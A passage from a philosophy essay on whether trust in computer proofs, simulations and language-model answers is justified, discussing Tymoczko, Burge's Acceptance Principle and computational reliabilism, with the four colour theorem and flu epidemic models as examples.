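An evidentialist has little difficulty with this history. In 1976 a mathematician who knew the theory could see why the method would work, and she knew that a second program had agreed with the first. That was fairly good evidence, since two programs written separately are unlikely to contain the same bug. In 1984 Appel described what he thought should satisfy most mathematicians with some background in computing: a copy of the program, a way of confirming the inputs, and output showing that the run had finished. Anyone still worried could write her own check, and the main remaining danger would be that she and the author had misread the same inputs. A second proof in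 the 1990s and a formal verification in 2005 added to the evidence, so on EJ belief in the theorem is now better supported, although the theorem and the original computation have not changed.

### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof should change how philosophers think about mathematics. One can set out his argument in five premises, drawing on Secco and Pereira's reconstruction:

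1. No mathematician has surveyed the whole proof of the four colour theorem, or could, because the reducibility tests are too long.
2. Mathematicians therefore believe that the configurations are reducible only because a computer reported it.
3. Their ground for believing the report is that carefully written programs, running on sound machines, reliably output truths.
4. That ground is empirical, because it depends on what people have learned from experience about programs and machines.
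5. If any part of the warrant for a belief is empirical, the whole warrant is empirical.

Tymoczko concluded that people know the four colour theorem only empirically, and he thought it was the first mathematical proposition known this way. He held that traditional proofs are convincing, surveyable and can be fully formalized. Because the proof of the four colour theorem was not surveyable, he argued that accepting it meant changing the concept of proof. He also rejected the views that mathematics relies only on proofs, has no empirical content, and is more certain than any natural science.

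Tymoczko's thesis concerns the kind of warrant people have for the theorem, and he assumed that they have one. He did not call himself an evidentialist, but premise 3 is what an evidentialist would expect. If a report supports a belief only together with evidence that its source is reliable, then mathematicians who are justified in believing the theorem must have such evidence, and the natural candidate is what they know about computers. Someone who rejects evidentialism can reject premise 3 and therefore the argument.

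The word "surveyable" in premise 1 is ambiguous. Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko sometimes uses it to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler between *local* surveyability, the ability to check each step, and *global* surveyability, the ability to see that the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Appel and Haken's proof is globally surveyable, since readers can see that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem. But it is not locally surveyable, which is all that premise 1 requires.

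Tymoczko also imagined a supercomputer that reports a proof that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent. The proof is too long and complex for any mathematician to follow beyond its outline. Should we accept the report, or decide that the evidence for the reliability of computers isn't good enough? Most people would surely suspect the machine. On the evidentialist view, this is because the evidence that a good computer is reliable may be strong enough to support a theorem that mathematicians already expected to be true, but far too weak to overturn arithmetic.

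### Is the theorem known empirically?

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with Tymoczko in 1980 that the grounds for the four colour theorem are partly empirical, but they rejected his claim that it was the first theorem of this kind. They held that calculation has empirical aspects whether a person or a machine does it. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper believes the answer partly because she thinks she copied the digits properly and didn't lose her place. If that makes her belief empirical, mathematicians have held empirical beliefs for as long as they have done calculations.

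In the same year, Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. Teller argued that if a computer uses the same methods of proof as people do, it produces a proof in the ordinary sense, and a worry that it made a mistake is a worry about whether the proof is correct. A student who cannot follow a brilliant mathematician's proof does not conclude that it is a proof in some special sense, and Teller saw no reason to treat the computer differently. Womack defends much the same position. She separates whether something is a proof from whether anyone can recognise it as one, and she argues that only physical limits, such as a limited lifespan, stop a person from doing what the computer did.

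Teller and Womack seem right about the concept of proof, but their point weakens the argument above less, because none of its five premises mentions that concept. When a student believes a theorem on the word of a brilliant mathematician, the theorem has an ordinary proof, but that proof is not her evidence for it. Someone who thinks her warrant comes from the mathematician's reputation can say the same about the computer.

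Dag Prawitz takes this middle position. According to Secco and Pereira, he agrees that people who rely on the computer know the theorem only a posteriori (empirically), but he thinks a computer's report that it has found a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. Prawitz thus distinguishes the kind of warrant from its strength, which Tymoczko tended to conflate. An empirical warrant can be stronger than an a priori one, as anyone who has compared her own long division with a pocket calculator's has probably found.

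Swart (1980), who had been testing configurations himself when Appel and Haken finished, took the opposite view. He argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. But he also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. This seems to concede part of the view he opposed, because mathematicians would hardly need another category if every way of arriving at a result supported it equally well.

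In *The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs*, McEvoy (2008) identifies four arguments that philosophers have used against the view that such proofs are a priori: some computer proofs are unsurveyable, our warrant for them involves empirical claims about how reliable computers are, the machine or the program may contain errors, and using a computer introduces an experiment into the proof. McEvoy rejects all four and concludes that there is no reason to deny that computer-assisted proofs are a priori.

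Three of the four do look weak. The length of a proof shows that people cannot get their warrant by reading it, but not what warrant they have instead. The possibility of error is not decisive either, since Kempe's readers faced it too and an a priori warrant can be open to defeat. Womack observes that whether a computer proof brings experiment into mathematics depends on what the program does. Michael Rabin's algorithm, for example, uses random choices to test whether a large number is prime, and she thinks that calling the result a proof would bring experiment into mathematics. Appel and Haken's program made no random choices and worked through a fixed list of cases.

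The argument from reliability is harder to dismiss. A reader who works through a proof on paper depends on her eyesight, but nobody counts her good eyesight among the proof's premises. It is a condition for reading the proof correctly. If the soundness of a computer is also a condition of that sort, the warrant for the theorem may be a priori. If it is part of the evidence, as Tymoczko's third premise requires, the warrant is empirical. An evidentialist who sides with Tymoczko has to explain how the computer differs from the eyes. One difference is that the reader can see the steps of a proof on paper and judge them herself, but she sees only the result of the computer's work.

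### From proofs to simulations

People who rely on a simulation need more evidence than people who rely on a computer proof, because they also need to know that the model fits the world.

John Symons and Ramón Alvarado argued in 2019 that trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. Without these, they warned, simulation risks becoming little more than speculation. They were partly answering Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms, who extend Burge's default entitlement to simulations, so that scientists may rely on an output unless they have a specific reason to doubt it. Symons and Alvarado reply that science has stricter norms than everyday life, where a person may take her memory or a stranger's directions on trust. They hold that a scientist who reports a result should be able to say what supports it.

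The models of the gas around Sagittarius A* apply well-established physics but failed tests against observation. Before anyone had made the comparison, Symons and Alvarado would have disagreed with Barberousse and Vorms about whether to trust the models, because there was neither a specific reason for doubt nor direct evidence of success. Once the astronomers knew about the failure, both sides would have advised caution. Symons and Alvarado would have pointed to the missing empirical support, and Barberousse and Vorms could have treated the mismatch as a defeater.

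Symons and Alvarado seem to have the stronger argument about that earlier period. Anyone who has worked with simulations knows that new code usually contains bugs and that new models often leave out something important. That knowledge is a reason to doubt an untested simulation. If so, a default entitlement would seldom last long enough for scientists to rely on it, and they would need the evidence that Symons and Alvarado ask for to restore their trust.

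The entitlement is more plausible for the narrower claim that the program has solved its equations. A physicist who uses a standard routine, as thousands of others have, can probably accept its output without investigating the routine herself. But an evidentialist will say that she does have evidence, because she knows that the routine is standard and that other people would have complained if it gave wrong answers.

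### Users who cannot judge the evidence

Most people who rely on computed results could not evaluate a test report if they had one. A farmer who reads that it will rain tomorrow knows nothing about the forecasting model, and it would be harsh to call her belief unjustified for that reason.

Evidentialists can reply that she has plenty of ordinary evidence. She has seen many forecasts come true, and she knows that pilots and fishermen rely on them. Feldman and Conee make a similar point about a child who sees a book. Part of the child's evidence that she is seeing a book is that people she has reason to trust have taught her to call such things books. On EJ, the word of others counts as evidence even for someone who cannot repeat the tests behind it.

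Some people may have no evidence that the machine is reliable. Feldman and Conee reject the idea that a standard must be one that people can meet. Some teachers set a standard for an A that most of their students cannot reach, and it is still the standard for an A. Feldman and Conee are answering a different argument, about attitudes that a person might be unable to form, but their reply applies here too. It is also less severe than it sounds, because EJ doesn't tell anyone to collect evidence, and the woman with the sealed box can suspend judgement.

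A greater difficulty is that EJ may require too little of such users. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic neural network that nobody has tested, and the staff assure patients that experts have approved it. A patient's belief in her diagnosis fits her evidence, so it is justified under EJ. Feldman and Conee would accept this, as they did with the inattentive physicist. But this means a whole population can justifiably believe the output of a machine that nobody has checked. Symons and Alvarado's demand is better suited to preventing this, because it applies to the people who build and use a model as well as to those who hear about its results.

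### Where the demand for evidence stops

A person who tests a program has to compare its output with something else, such as another program's output, a printed table or her own calculation. If she needs evidence that the program is reliable, she apparently also needs evidence that the table or her arithmetic is reliable, and then evidence for whatever supports that. This chain of evidence either goes on forever, circles back on itself, or ends with a source she relies on without evidence that it is reliable. If she may rely on one source in that way, the evidentialist has to explain why she may not rely on the computer in the same way.

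EJ requires evidence, but not evidence that every source is reliable. Feldman and Conee think that experience can supply some evidence directly. When they ask why ordinary sight is any better than clairvoyance, one of their answers is that a person who sees a book has a conscious experience that supports her belief, whereas the clairvoyant's belief may come without one. On this answer, the chain of evidence can end in experience, but it cannot end with the computer. Seeing a printout that reads "reducible" is evidence of what is on the paper, but concluding anything about the configuration requires a further reason.

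Their other answer covers a clairvoyant who has visions. They say ordinary perceptions are still better supported than the visions, because ordinary perceptions fit together and other people confirm them. This answer is more exposed to the regress, since a person learns what other people say by seeing and hearing them. Evidentialists who rely on it have to accept that sources can support one another in a circle, which many philosophers do accept, within limits.

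Mathematicians can shorten the chain. The computer scientist John McCarthy suggested in a draft *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) that the four colour theorem should rest on a single run of a program that someone had proved correct. A proof-checking program could check that proof, and people might in turn prove things about the checking program. This creates a smaller regress, because something has to check the last proof. The regress can stop when the remaining program is short enough for people to read, although they still have to trust the hardware that runs it.

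The regress counts against the strong claim that nobody may rely on any source without evidence that it is reliable, but it doesn't show that computers are an exception. People can't test their memory without using it, because they have to remember what they were testing, so nobody could get independent evidence that memory as a whole is reliable. People can test a computer with pencil and paper, at least on small cases such as a ring of six countries. An evidentialist can therefore exempt memory but not machines, provided she can explain why being able to get evidence means that people need it.

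## Burge's view: a default right to accept the output

Tyler Burge holds that people have a default entitlement to rely on perception, memory and other people's words, and that they don't need evidence for a source merely because they could get some. In 1998 he extended this entitlement to computer print-outs and argued that the warrant it gives for a theorem can be a priori. He later changed his mind about communication, which undermines his claim that the warrant from a computer can be a priori, but not the default entitlement itself.

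### Entitlement without evidence

Burge thinks philosophers have made knowledge too intellectual. A small child who sees a ball knows it is there, even though she has no concept of evidence and could not defend her eyesight to a sceptic. In a review of *Cognition through Understanding*, Burge's 2013 collection of papers, Begby notes that philosophers who require reasons for knowledge have to conclude that young children and animals know nothing, and that some accept this. Burge would rather give up the requirement than accept that conclusion.

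As Graham explains, someone entitled to rely on her sight does not need an argument that it is reliable, but her sight must be reliable when it works normally in normal conditions. This entitlement is not a kind of evidence. Feldman and Conee would defend the child's belief by pointing to her visual experience, which is something she has, whereas Burge points to a well-functioning visual system, about which she may know nothing. His view resembles reliabilism, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that no entitlement consists purely in reliability.

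A belief can have both kinds of warrant. If Burge is right, someone who reads on a print-out that every configuration passed is entitled to believe it. If she has also studied the tests of the program, she has a justification as well. Burge does not deny that this evidence helps, but he holds that her belief was warranted without it.

### The Acceptance Principle

Burge stated his principle about other people's words in "Content Preservation" (1993). A person is entitled to accept anything that is intelligible to her and presented as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. This Acceptance Principle covers writing as well as speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his argument for it in three steps:

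1. Speech or writing indicates a thought of the kind that can be true or false.
2. Such a thought indicates a rational source.
3. One can rely on rational sources to present truths.

The last step justifies reliance only if other things are equal. Burge regards each step as a priori, so his argument does not depend on evidence that speakers mostly tell the truth. He thinks the link between understanding a message and having some right to believe it follows from the nature of reason. The idea resembles the principle of charity, on which an interpreter should start by assuming that speakers are mostly right. Begby repeats Burge's story of asking W. V. Quine, in whose work that principle is central, whether it rested on experience. Quine said nothing for a full minute and then answered, "Perhaps it's not."

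The step from rational sources to truth is the easiest to doubt, since rational people lie, sometimes with good reason. According to Graham, Burge answers that an assertion is a sign that the speaker has reasons for what she says and is committed to its truth, and that reasons and commitment together are a prima facie sign of truth. A liar fakes the commitment, but Burge's view allows for this because he is describing a default, which a hearer abandons when she has grounds for suspicion. It is harder to see how the default could survive if most intelligible text came from sources with no commitment to truth.

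The hearer doesn't need to know any of this. The Acceptance Principle is a philosopher's description of her right. She doesn't use it as a premise, just as she doesn't use a theory of optics when she looks at a tree.

Her default warrant is not yet knowledge. In one of Graham's examples, Steve tells Rachel that housecats are smaller than koalas, and she believes him. She has the same warrant whether he knows this or is guessing, but if he is guessing, she doesn't know it. On Burge's view, then, the two mathematicians with identical printouts have the same default warrant to believe that every configuration passed. But only the one with the sound machine is in a position to know it, because the other's printout came from a run that had gone wrong.

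### Memory in a long proof

Burge models his view on the way memory works in reasoning. Suppose a mathematician proves a lemma on the first page of a proof and uses it on the tenth. She relies on the lemma without arguing that she seems to remember proving it, that her memory is usually right, and that the lemma is therefore probably true. If she did argue this way, every long proof would have a premise about somebody's memory.

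Burge calls this *purely preservative memory*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with remembering an event, such as a birthday party, and with recalling a fact. Purely preservative memory preserves an earlier step in the reasoning and whatever warrant it had. If the lemma had an a priori warrant on the first page, it still has one on the tenth. Memory has to work properly for this to happen, but it adds no support of its own.

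Graham warns that readers sometimes confuse two uses Burge makes of this comparison. First, Burge compares memory with communication, since a report can carry a warrant from one person to another as memory carries it from one time to another. He thought most people at some point knew the Pythagorean theorem a priori in this way, on a teacher's word and without a proof. Second, he compares memory with the perception of words. A listener has to hear a sentence to understand it, much as the mathematician has to remember the lemma to use it. Burge argued that hearing adds no more to the listener's warrant than remembering adds to the mathematician's.

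### Accepting the print-out

Burge applied these ideas to computers in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). He holds that the computer's reliability is a condition of the warrant, not a premise as Tymoczko thought. The machine has to work properly, just as memory does, but the reader doesn't first have to believe that it does. He writes that "resources for rationality are, other things equal, to be believed", and that readers have a prima facie, a priori entitlement to accept the intelligible statements on a print-out.

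Duede and Davey, who defend Burge, say the resources he has in mind include memory, and eyesight when someone inspects a diagram in a proof. They exclude thermometers, because trusting a thermometer involves more than reasoning. They class the four colour program with memory because it carried out reasoning that Appel and Haken understood and could in principle have done themselves. A mathematician who reads that every configuration in the unavoidable set is reducible infers the theorem from that, without relying on any claim about machines.

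An evidentialist can object that people can test a computer but not their memory as a whole. Burge's account of testimony suggests a reply, because people can test their friends too. Someone could record everything a friend tells her for a month and check how much of it was true. Hardly anyone does this before believing a friend who says the shop is shut, and a small child could not do it before learning most of what she knows from her parents. If people may trust each other without running a test they could run, the possibility of testing a computer does not show that they must test it before trusting it. The evidentialist will say that adults have years of informal experience with both friends and computers. This is true, and it makes it hard to find an adult whose trust would show which theory is right.

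A reader loses the right to accept a print-out when she has reason to doubt it. Learning that the machine was malfunctioning would remove her warrant. She might also lose it if a second program gave a different result, or if the print-out contradicted something much better supported, as in Tymoczko's story of the supercomputer that reports an inconsistency in arithmetic.

Testing fits awkwardly into this account. Duede and Davey say that Appel and Haken's tests established only that the machine could do their reasoning for them, and that the reasoning was still the ground for the theorem. But programmers expect bugs in new code, so they could hardly rely on a default right before testing it. Burge can say that the tests remove a defeater without becoming part of what supports the theorem. This distinction makes no practical difference to the programmer, who has to run the tests either way,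 but it matters more for someone who reads the result years later and has never thought about bugs or tests. Burge counts her as warranted, but an evidentialist would ask what evidence she has.

### How a warrant could be a priori if one has to read it

In the 1990s Burge argued that a warrant can be a priori even when the believer had to look at a piece of paper to get it, because looking only triggers the belief and isn't part of the warrant. He limited the claim to statements that people can understand without checking their surroundings, such as "2 is a prime number." This excludes "That is brand new," because the listener has to see what the speaker is pointing at.

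Graham treats Burge's reasons as a cumulative case that falls short of a proof. One reason is that people see marks on paper but understand, rather than see, what the marks mean, and understanding is an intellectual ability. Another is a comparison with geometry, where a student may need a drawing to grasp a theorem, but on the traditional view her warrant comes from understanding the theorem, regardless of what made her think of it.

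Burge also imagined creatures whose assertions travel by a reliable physical route straight into one another's brains and produce understanding there, without sight or hearing. He thought that these creatures could learn from each other and that their warrant would not depend on the senses. If understanding alone provides their warrant, perhaps it also provides warrant for people, even though people need their eyes and ears to receive what others assert.

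### What the critics said

The critics mostly attacked this claim about perception and did not dispute the default right. In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, Christensen and Kornblith (1997) ask what happens when a believer finds out that she may have been hallucinating. A student who proves the Pythagorean theorem with the help of a diagram, and then learns that the diagram was never there, keeps her warrant because she still understands why the theorem is true. But if Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner, and Ben later gets evidence that he imagined the conversation, he loses his warrant. Ben already understood what it would be for there to be a stop sign on the corner, and he learned that Mary said there was one by hearing her.

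Christensen and Kornblith also apply Burge's own definition, on which an a priori warrant does not rely on the specifics of sense experience. Ben would have lacked an essential part of his warrant for believing that there was an apple if he had seen an orange on the table, and for believing that it was three o'clock if he had heard Mary say "four o'clock". The specifics of what he sees or hears seem to matter equally in both cases.

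Anna-Sara Malmgren published another criticism in 2006. As Graham presents it, she thinks Burge needs the principle that a perception can support a belief only if the two represent the same things. People see words but form beliefs about what someone asserted, so on that principle seeing the words could not support the belief. She then shows that the principle is false. Someone who sees the lights on in a professor's office may conclude that the professor is in, and seeing the lights supports that conclusion even though the person sees only the lights.

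Graham replies that Burge never stated such a principle and would hardly have used analogies and imaginary creatures if he had held it. He is probably right about Burge. Malmgren also argued that we can know that *someone* asserted a thing only by first knowing that a particular person did, which always takes experience. Graham has a good answer to this too, since one can understand a message without knowing who sent it. For example, the reader of an unsigned note knows that someone has claimed the bridge is closed. But Graham's answer doesn't change the fact that she had to see the note.

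Anne Bezuidenhout had raised a different problem in "Is Verbal Communication a Purely Preservative Process?" (1998). Drawing on work by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, she argued that the words people use seldom settle what they mean. If a guest says "I've eaten", her host has to work out that she means this evening and is declining dinner. A hearer who has to infer the message from context is not simply receiving the speaker's content intact, as someone does when remembering a lemma.

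Her objection is strong when applied to ordinary conversation but much weaker when applied to the 1976 print-outs. Appel and Haken fixed in advance what each output would mean so that nobody would have to guess. In this respect, a computer running such a program fits Burge's picture of communication better than most people do.

### Burge's change of mind

By 2011 Burge had concluded that the warrant people get from one another's words is always empirical. According to Begby, he admitted that he "was never comfortable with" his earlier view and had always seen that it went against common sense. He had kept it because he repeatedly found that objections didn't show him what was wrong with it.

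According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge at first concluded that a hearer's warrant could not rest on perception, even in part, because it can survive when she fails to identify the utterance correctly by perception. He later came to think that it survives in such cases only because people can presume, on a massive scale, that their perception is reliable.

Graham connects the change with Burge's later work on perception. On Burge's general theory, a warrant comes from a competence that reliably leads to truth. The human competence for understanding speech includes telling one sound or letter from another, and a person who did this badly would understand badly. Perceiving well is therefore part of the competence, so the resulting warrant is empirical.

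Burge could no longer rely on his earlier arguments. The creatures who communicate without senses may have an a priori warrant, but human beings communicate through their senses. The geometry student can mistake what her teacher drew and still understand the theorem, whereas a listener who relies on a report has to identify correctly what was reported. Memory preserves a content that the thinker already had, while communication introduces the new fact that somebody has asserted it.

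Burge calls the resulting warrant "barely empirical", because perception serves mainly to connect one mind with another. He kept the Acceptance Principle, the a priori argument for it, and the claim that a hearer does not need to infer that the speaker's words are true.

Commentators disagree about how much Burge's critics had anticipated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that none of them identified the specific problem that changed his mind. Begby finds it "mildly distressing" that Burge presented the point as new, and says that Malmgren had explored it in detail. Christensen and Kornblith's 1997 story about the stop sign also comes very close to Burge's later remark that a listener has to get the report right. The explanation that perceiving well is a working part of the competence to understand seems to be Burge's own, though the critics had already given good reasons to reject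 his original conclusion.

### What remains of the claim about computers

The passages Graham and Begby quote, in which Burge retracts his earlier view, are about what people say to one another and don't mention computer proof. But his reason applies directly to it. Someone who learns from a print-out that a configuration is reducible has to see that the word is "reducible" and not "irreducible". If she misreads it, she will form a false belief even if the computation was sound. Her warrant depends on her eyesight just as Ben's depends on his hearing. So on Burge's later view, people who accept the four colour theorem from a print-out have an empirical warrant for it.

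Tymoczko also concluded that the warrant is empirical, on the grounds that it rested on evidence about programs and machines. On Burge's later view, it is empirical because people have to read the result, which makes the conclusion much less significant. They would have to read or hear the result even if Haken had checked every configuration himself and sent them a letter. By the same reasoning, a pupil who takes the Pythagorean theorem on her teacher's word also has an empirical warrant, so the four colour theorem can't be the first piece of mathematics that anyone knew empirically.

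The reasoning may apply to more cases than Burge intended. Suppose a mathematician writes a lemma in her notebook on Monday and uses it on Thursday without going through the proof again. She has to read her own handwriting correctly, and she may have forgotten writing the lemma. If reading a colleague's letter makes her warrant barely empirical, reading her own notes seems to do the same. Many mathematicians would then hold much of their own work on barely empirical grounds. This may be acceptable, since an empirical warrant can still be strong, but it would make the label "empirical" less interesting than Tymoczko and his critics took it to be.

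The a priori warrant survives when the reader does the reasoning herself. A mathematician who follows McCune's half-page computer proof of the Robbins conjecture is in the same position as the geometry student. If she later found she had dreamed the print-out, she would still have understood a correct proof.

Duede and Davey defended the a priori claim for Appel and Haken in 2024, well after Burge had given up the view of communication behind it. They rely more on the comparison with memory than on the one with other people's words. They can argue that a program that carries out its authors' own reasoning is more like part of their minds than like another person writing to them. But Appel and Haken still had to read the output, and Burge came to treat that need as what distinguishes communication from memory.

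None of this affects the default right. A reader can be entitled to accept a print-out without prior evidence about the machine, whether her warrant is a priori or barely empirical. For anyone deciding what to believe, the default right is the more important half of Burge's 1998 claim.

### Speaker, relay or instrument

The Acceptance Principle rests on an argument about rational sources, so how far it extends depends on whether a program is a rational source. The four colour program clearly was not, since it had no thoughts about maps and no commitments. If the print-outs had a rational source, it was Appel and Haken.

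One could therefore treat the program as a relay for its authors' thoughts, like a telephone, except that Appel and Haken did not know whether a given configuration was reducible until the program reported it. Burge at first held that a person can learn something from a chain of communication only if someone in the chain already knows it. On that view, nobody could have learned from the program that the last configuration was reducible. A defender of computer proof needs the weaker requirement that, according to Graham, Burge later adopted. Under it, the chain must contain a suitable body of warrants, but no one in the chain has to know the result.

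A better description separates what Appel and Haken could vouch for from what the machine did. They could vouch for the conditional claim that if the program runs correctly and classifies a configuration as reducible, then the configuration is reducible. A reader who accepts this takes their word for it, and the Acceptance Principle applies in the ordinary way. The program's output and whether it ran correctly are facts about a physical machine in Illinois, and for those facts the machine is an instrument.

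Christensen and Kornblith argue that there may be little difference between relying on a person and relying on an instrument. Ben can learn that it is three o'clock by asking Mary or by looking at a clock. Either way, he perceives something that stands for the time by convention, and he does not reason about whether Mary or clocks are reliable. Burge had written that the link between words and their subject matter "involves a mind". Christensen and Kornblith reply that the link between a dial and the time equally involves a clock, and that minds belong to the same causal order as clocks. If Ben's belief is a priori when he asks Mary, it should also be a priori when he consults a clock, a thermometer or a compass. The same would then apply to a biologist's beliefs about a virus, formed by looking at electron micrographs.

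They meant this as an argument against a priori warrant, and Burge has since conceded that point. It now raises the question of whether a default right to believe Mary without evidence about her would also let Ben believe the clock without evidence about it.

A defender of the Acceptance Principle can still point out that Mary, unlike a device, responds to reasons, including ones that nobody prepared her for. If she knows that the power failed last night, she will think twice before reading out the time from the kitchen clock, while the clock will go on showing the wrong hour. Most programs resemble the clock, since they detect only the faults that someone thought to check for. This gives some reason to trust people by default, and to extend that trust to devices only through the people who build, maintain and complain about them.

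The woman with two unlabelled boxes, one a calculator and the other a random circuit, illustrates the limit of the Acceptance Principle. An unexplained green lamp presents nothing as true, so the principle gives her no right to believe the statement she typed in. If each maker had written "green means true" on the lid, Burge's view would have given her a default warrant whichever box she used, because the maker would have told her what the lamp meant. Only the calculator, however, could have given her knowledge. Evidentialists would reach much the same verdict by counting the labels as evidence.

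### Fluent text from a language model

A language model's answers look much more like testimony than a lamp does. Suppose a user asks whether a theorem holds for all finite groups, and she understands every word of the reply, which begins by stating that it does. Philosophers disagree about whether such output is testimony, and Burge's account can be used to argue for either side.

The case for treating the output as testimony starts from grammar. Burge holds that a declarative sentence is by default a sign that someone is presenting its content as true, and a hearer needs no theory of the speaker's intentions to take it that way. Graham stresses that the Acceptance Principle is fully general, so the hearer doesn't have to know who the speaker is either. Developers also train these systems to answer questions correctly and offer them to the public for that purpose, so their sentences are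 meant to say how things are. Demanding too much sophistication of a source would not fit Burge's approach. A three-year-old who reports that the dog has got out is telling her father something, although she has no idea what an assertion is.

However, a speaker who asserts something false is usually obliged to retract it or explain herself, and people trust her less. It is unclear who bears this obligation when a model produces a falsehood. The developers have not read the sentence and seldom vouch for individual answers. The model may produce an apology, but it is doubtful whether it takes responsibility by doing so, just as it is doubtful whether it asserted anything. The same system will also write a short story or an advertisement on request, in the same confident declarative sentences. When an actor on stage shouts that the theatre is on fire, the audience stays seated because everyone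 knows that lines in a play are not assertions. Knowing that a paragraph came from a language model might similarly stop readers from treating its declarative sentences as assertions.

The division of labour that worked for the four colour program does not help much with language models. Appel and Haken could vouch that whatever their program reported as reducible was reducible, but no developer can vouch that whatever a language model states is true. The model was trained on the writing of millions of people, many of whom asserted things and had reasons for them, and it might count as a relay for those people when its output matches what some of them wrote, as it sometimes does. But a sentence that nobody has written before does not obviously carry anyone's warrant, and the reader usually cannot tell which kind she is reading.

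Burge's argument runs into difficulty at the inference from intelligible text to thought. Before language models, anyone who found several coherent paragraphs on a new subject could safely conclude that someone had thought about it. If language models think in the relevant sense, that conclusion still holds, and the user may be dealing with a new kind of rational source. If they don't, a reader who knows where the text came from can no longer treat it as a sign of thought. So she can't appeal to the Acceptance Principle until she has settled whether language models think, a question that divides philosophers, whereas a child can believe her mother without settling anything of the kind.

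Burge's view also depends on normal conditions. For perception, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires reliability in the kind of environment that helped to form a person's perceptual abilities. If something similar holds for understanding language, the relevant environment for most people now using these systems is the one where they learned to take in what others say, among human speakers who at least usually knew whether they were telling a story. Being reliable among people doesn't show that their trust is reliable with a machine. Someone who grows up talking to language models might be in a different position, but only if those models are generally right.

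Even a generous reading of the principle would give most users little to rely on. Anyone who has used a language model for long has probably seen it state falsehoods as fluently as truths, which is a reason for doubt. A reader who doesn't know that a machine wrote the paragraph may keep her default warrant, as the victim of a good liar does. But the user who asked about finite groups knows that a model produced her answer, so she needs either a proof she can follow or some further ground for trusting the system on such questions.

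## The reliabilist view: trust rests on the reliability of the process

Most people who rely on a forecast or a medical scan cannot explain how the computer produced it, and few know how the program was tested. Evidentialists look for other evidence that these people have, and Burge holds that they have a default right to believe what a suitable source presents as true. Reliabilists think they may need neither if the process behind the belief is in fact reliable.

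### Goldman's principle

Alvin Goldman gave this view its standard form in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). He observed that the beliefs people regard as unjustified tend to come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, while those they regard as justified tend to come from good eyesight, memory or careful reasoning. The bad sources often produce errors and the good ones seldom do, so he proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable its source is. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) state his principle as the claim that if S's believing p at time t results from m, and m is a reliable process, then S's belief in p at t is justified.

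A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs. It can fail occasionally and still be reliable, but one success isn't enough. Goldman did not say how high the success rate must be, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification was vague on this point.

He added two qualifications. He required only that reasoning be *conditionally* reliable, meaning that it usually gives true conclusions when its inputs are true, because nobody can expect it to produce truths from false premises. He also allowed for defeat. A belief is unjustified if the believer could also have used another reliable process that would have led her to give the belief up. A mathematician who ignores an emailed report that the computer is faulty is unjustified in believing its output, because a moment's reasoning would have changed her mind.

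The principle suits opaque systems because it doesn't require anyone to know the steps of the process. Humphreys wrote in 2004 that computational science would have to stop insisting on transparency, and that describing what should replace this requirement would need a long work of its own. Durán and Formanek offer one possible replacement.

### Computational reliabilism

They accept that people cannot follow the computations in most simulations, but deny that justification requires following them. The principle of their computational reliabilism is the same as Goldman's, except that m is a reliable computer simulation and p is a proposition about its results. The proposition may be specific, for example that the results suggest a rise in Arctic temperatures, or general, for example that the results are accurate enough for their intended use.

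Durán and Formanek disagree with Goldman about whether anyone needs reasons to think the process is reliable. On Goldman's view, someone who learns arithmetic from a sound textbook is justified in believing it even if she cannot show that the textbook is sound. Durán and Formanek object that this does not explain why scientists work so hard to test their programs. They therefore hold that a person can be justified in believing a result because the simulation is reliable, without showing that it is, but that a researcher who thinks a particular way of testing the simulation is reliable must give reasons for thinking so.

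Durán and Formanek need the second step because one unreliable process can make another unreliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from a random arrangement of households. If the program that supplies the random numbers is defective, researchers cannot trust the results, however good the rest of the code is. Trust in a simulation therefore depends on a chain of reliable processes, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

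### Four sources of reliability

People cannot judge a simulation by following its steps, so Durán and Formanek look for grounds for trusting it outside the computation. They name verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Several of their examples come from a 2010 study in which Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One is an agent-based model whose simulated individuals have contacts based on detailed data about Italian society. The other, GLEaM, divides the world into small cells, assigns each to its closest airport, and uses data on flights and other travel to move people between the resulting regions. Within a region, it assumes people mix evenly, except for differences by age.

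Verification establishes that a program solves its model's equations accurately. Durán and Formanek don't apply it to the flu simulations, but a simple test is easy to devise. In a large population that mixes evenly, the fraction z of people who eventually catch the disease in a major outbreak satisfies

1 − z = e^(−R₀z),

where R₀ is the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. If R₀ is 1.5, z is about 0.58. A programmer can switch off travel and age differences in GLEaM, set R₀ to 1.5, and see whether about 58 per cent of the simulated people catch flu. An answer of 70 per cent would reveal a mistake. An answer of 58 per cent would support the program's arithmetic, but it would not show that real people mix evenly, and they don't.

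To validate a simulation, researchers compare its output with measurements of the real epidemic, extend the comparison to the conditions in which they mean to use the simulation, and decide whether it is accurate enough. With the flu models, they could compare simulated weekly cases with the cases doctors recorded in an earlier epidemic. Extending the comparison is the risky step, because a new strain may spread differently. Durán and Formanek also count agreement between the two simulations as a kind of validation. That seems generous, since two models can agree and both be wrong about Italy.

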